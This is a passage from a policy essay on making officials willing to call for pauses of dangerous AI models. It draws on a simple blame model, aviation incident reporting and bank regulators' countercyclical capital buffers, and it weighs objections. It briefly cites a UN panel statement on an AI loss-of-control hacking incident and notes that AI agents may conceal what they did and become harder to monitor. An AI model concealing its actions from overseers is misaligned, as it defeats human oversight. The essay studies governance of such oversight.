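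In the earlier invented example, though, a pause cost five companies $10 billion each, and few ministers would want to defend paying $50 billion to some of the richest companies in the world. Developers who expected to be paid for every halt would also have less reason to make their models safe. The government could pay only when the alarm proved false, but then everyone would know whose memo had led to the payment, which could raise F instead of lowering it.

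### Judging officials by what they knew

A fair review assesses whether a call was sensible given the evidence at the time. Such a review helps officials more than raising r, which protects only those who turn out to be right. Even if r were 1, the official in the example would need a 63% chance of danger before calling for a pause.

Suppose instead that a review clears anyone who made a sensible call, with probability v, whether or not the danger was real. The expected blame for calling a pause is then F(1 − v), and the expected blame for silence is still paM. The official calls for a pause when:

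p > F(1 − v) / (aM)

With v at 95%, the threshold falls to 8%. But a fair review must also clear people who had good reasons to keep quiet. If the review halved the blame for a missed danger, the threshold would rise to 17%.

Aviation has the most admired system of this kind. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes, and lawyers can't use its conclusions in a suit for damages.

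AI safety experts often point to this record. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about the summer's hacking incident, Qinghua Lu named aviation incident reporting as something to build on, but warned that such practices may not be enough as AI agents become more capable and harder to monitor. An AI agent may also conceal what it did, a problem air accident investigators don't face when they examine wreckage.

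A bigger problem with the aviation comparison is that aviation's rules mostly protect people who report that something went wrong, whereas an evaluator who recommends a pause is predicting that something will, and may never be able to prove it. To judge the prediction fairly, reviewers would need to see what the evaluator believed when making it. The evaluator could record a probability, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it, in a form that can't be altered later. The NRC's staff finished writing down their reasons for the Davis-Besse decision a year late, which left people arguing about what the staff had really thought.

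Reviewers can learn almost nothing about an evaluator's judgement from a single prediction of a 10% chance, whether or not the event happens. They could learn much more from fifty predictions about smaller questions, such as whether a second team will repeat the result or whether the developer's fix will hold for a month. An institute with a good record on those predictions could cite it when someone called its recommendation alarmist.

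The main weakness of a fair review is that the public may ignore it. Harvey Fineberg's committee cleared the World Health Organization of misconduct over the 2009 flu, but fear of more criticism still helped delay the alarm over Ebola.

### How bank regulators prepare for a crisis nobody can see

None of these examples shows whether better rules make officials more willing to impose visible losses to prevent a disaster that might not happen. The best evidence on that comes from banking.

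A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on a new tool, the countercyclical capital buffer. It lets officials order every bank in the country to hold extra capital when lending is growing dangerously fast. Banks usually get a year to comply. When a downturn comes, officials release the buffer immediately so banks can keep lending.

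Officials who raise the buffer face much the same problem as an evaluator who wants a pause. During a boom, borrowers, banks and politicians are doing well and don't want anyone to interfere. The drawbacks are immediate, while the benefit, a crisis prevented or made milder, is hard to verify. The order also covers a whole industry, as a pause would.

Many countries created committees of the central bank, the finance ministry and other regulators to watch for such dangers. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, studied 58 countries to see whether the design of these committees made a difference. Twelve of the countries had a committee before the crisis, and 47 had one by 2017.

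Most of the committees could do little beyond discussion. Edge and Liang checked whether each had a basis in law, a designated chair, a voting process, and some means of getting action. Only 13 had all four. Two of those could set the buffer themselves, and the other 11 could make formal recommendations through "comply or explain" or similar powers. Another eight committees had the first three but no such powers. The weakest 13 were mostly informal and seldom voted.

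Between 2015 and May 2019, 14 countries raised the buffer above zero, about a quarter of those with a system for using it. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to raise it as countries with the weakest. Those with stronger committees also responded more to rapid lending growth, which suggests that they were reacting to danger and not just inclined to regulate.

Countries whose committees had four or more member agencies were less likely to use the buffer than countries that had left the job to a single agency, apparently because more people could hold up a decision. A recommendation to pause AI that needed the agreement of the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House could easily be held up in the same way.

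The most surprising result is that political involvement went with greater use of the buffer. The chance of using it was about 45% to 50% where the committee or the finance ministry set it, or where the committee had a formal role in advising on it. That was three times the chance where an ordinary bank regulator decided, whether or not the regulator was part of the central bank. Edge and Liang (2019) had already noted in early slides on the project that central banks showed no such advantage. In the final version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, Edge and Liang (2022) again found that use was most likely where the committee or the finance ministry had direct authority.

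The results are the opposite of what we would expect if insulation from politics made officials brave, since central banks are among the most independent bodies in any government and finance ministers answer directly to a prime minister or president. Edge and Liang suggest that a body with a new duty has to build a new process for assessing risk, whereas an existing regulator keeps assessing banks one by one. It may also help that a minister who takes part in the decision can't later blame the technical staff for it, though the study didn't test that.

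Strong committees may not have caused countries to raise the buffer, since a country that suffered badly in 2008 might have done both in response to the crisis. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of rescuing banks or the share of loans that had gone bad, and the differences remained. The countries with the strongest and weakest committees were also fairly similar, as most were rich and had large financial sectors and a strong rule of law. But no statistical control can fully measure how frightened a country's politicians were, and only 14 countries had used the buffer at all.

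The study can't isolate the effect of "comply or explain" either, because the strongest committees had it alongside votes, chairs and laws. Edge and Liang also didn't try to judge whether raising the buffer was the right decision, and the strong committees may have been quicker to raise false alarms.

They found no link between strong committees and the extra capital that countries demand from their biggest banks. They attribute this to an international formula that largely fixes the amount, leaving committees little to decide. The finding fits the idea that a limit fixed in advance matters more than the courage of whoever applies it. But it could also reflect the lack of variation in the data, since 25 of the 52 countries had chosen a minimum of exactly 1%.

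Many governments seem not to have wanted strong committees. In an earlier paper, Edge and Liang concluded that countries had given little weight to whether their institutions could act and a lot to political considerations. An AI panel that a government sets up quickly after an incident could likewise have distinguished members and regular meetings but no power to compel anyone to act.

Some bank regulators avoid the problem by changing the default. Britain's regulator expects to keep its countercyclical capital buffer above zero even in normal times, and A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024) describes an international review of countries that do this. Officials in those countries don't have to announce in the middle of a boom that something is wrong. A government could apply the same idea to AI by making every developer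 wait, say, three weeks between the end of testing and release. An evaluator with a bad result would then only need to ask for a longer wait. Developers wouldn't need approval, because they could still release the model if nobody objected.

### Unaccountable experts, constant alarms and determined leaders

There is a strong democratic case for letting leaders overrule unelected people, and one objection to these rules is that they give such people power. The objection doesn't defeat most of the rules, because they leave the decision with the leader and only make that decision harder to hide.

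Fixed limits can stop a company without any further decision, so elected leaders should choose them, and evaluators should only measure whether a model has passed them. Leaders would also set the limits before they knew which company would suffer, which makes it harder for that company to lobby them. Some leaders might welcome fixed limits, because a minister who stops a popular product can say the rule required it.

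Officials who lose nothing by raising an alarm may raise too many. In the worked example, if F fell from 10 to 0.01, the official would call for a pause at a danger of about 0.2%, and such a pause would on average do society six times as much harm as it prevented. The official would match society's threshold of 1% if F were about 0.06. Being wrong should therefore embarrass evaluators a little, but not end their careers. Nobody can set blame this precisely, and F at real institutes is probably still much closer to 10 than to 0.01. A published record of each institute's past predictions would provide about the right amount of embarrassment.

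The hardest objection to answer is that a determined leader can still reject a recommendation to pause. A president can publish a bad reason for rejecting it and wait for news coverage to fade. Leaders can also repeal a rule, leave posts empty or cut an institute's budget, and an agency can quickly drop a rule that exists only in its own policy. Putting the rule in law makes removing it slower and more public, but a government with a secure majority can change the law too.

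Foreign leaders can add to the pressure. The EU has the most complete set of these rules, but The Next Web reported that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. If the scientific panel sent an alert about an American model, the Commission would have to weigh the danger against the risk of a trade war, and the AI Act would not require it to tell the panel which had mattered more.
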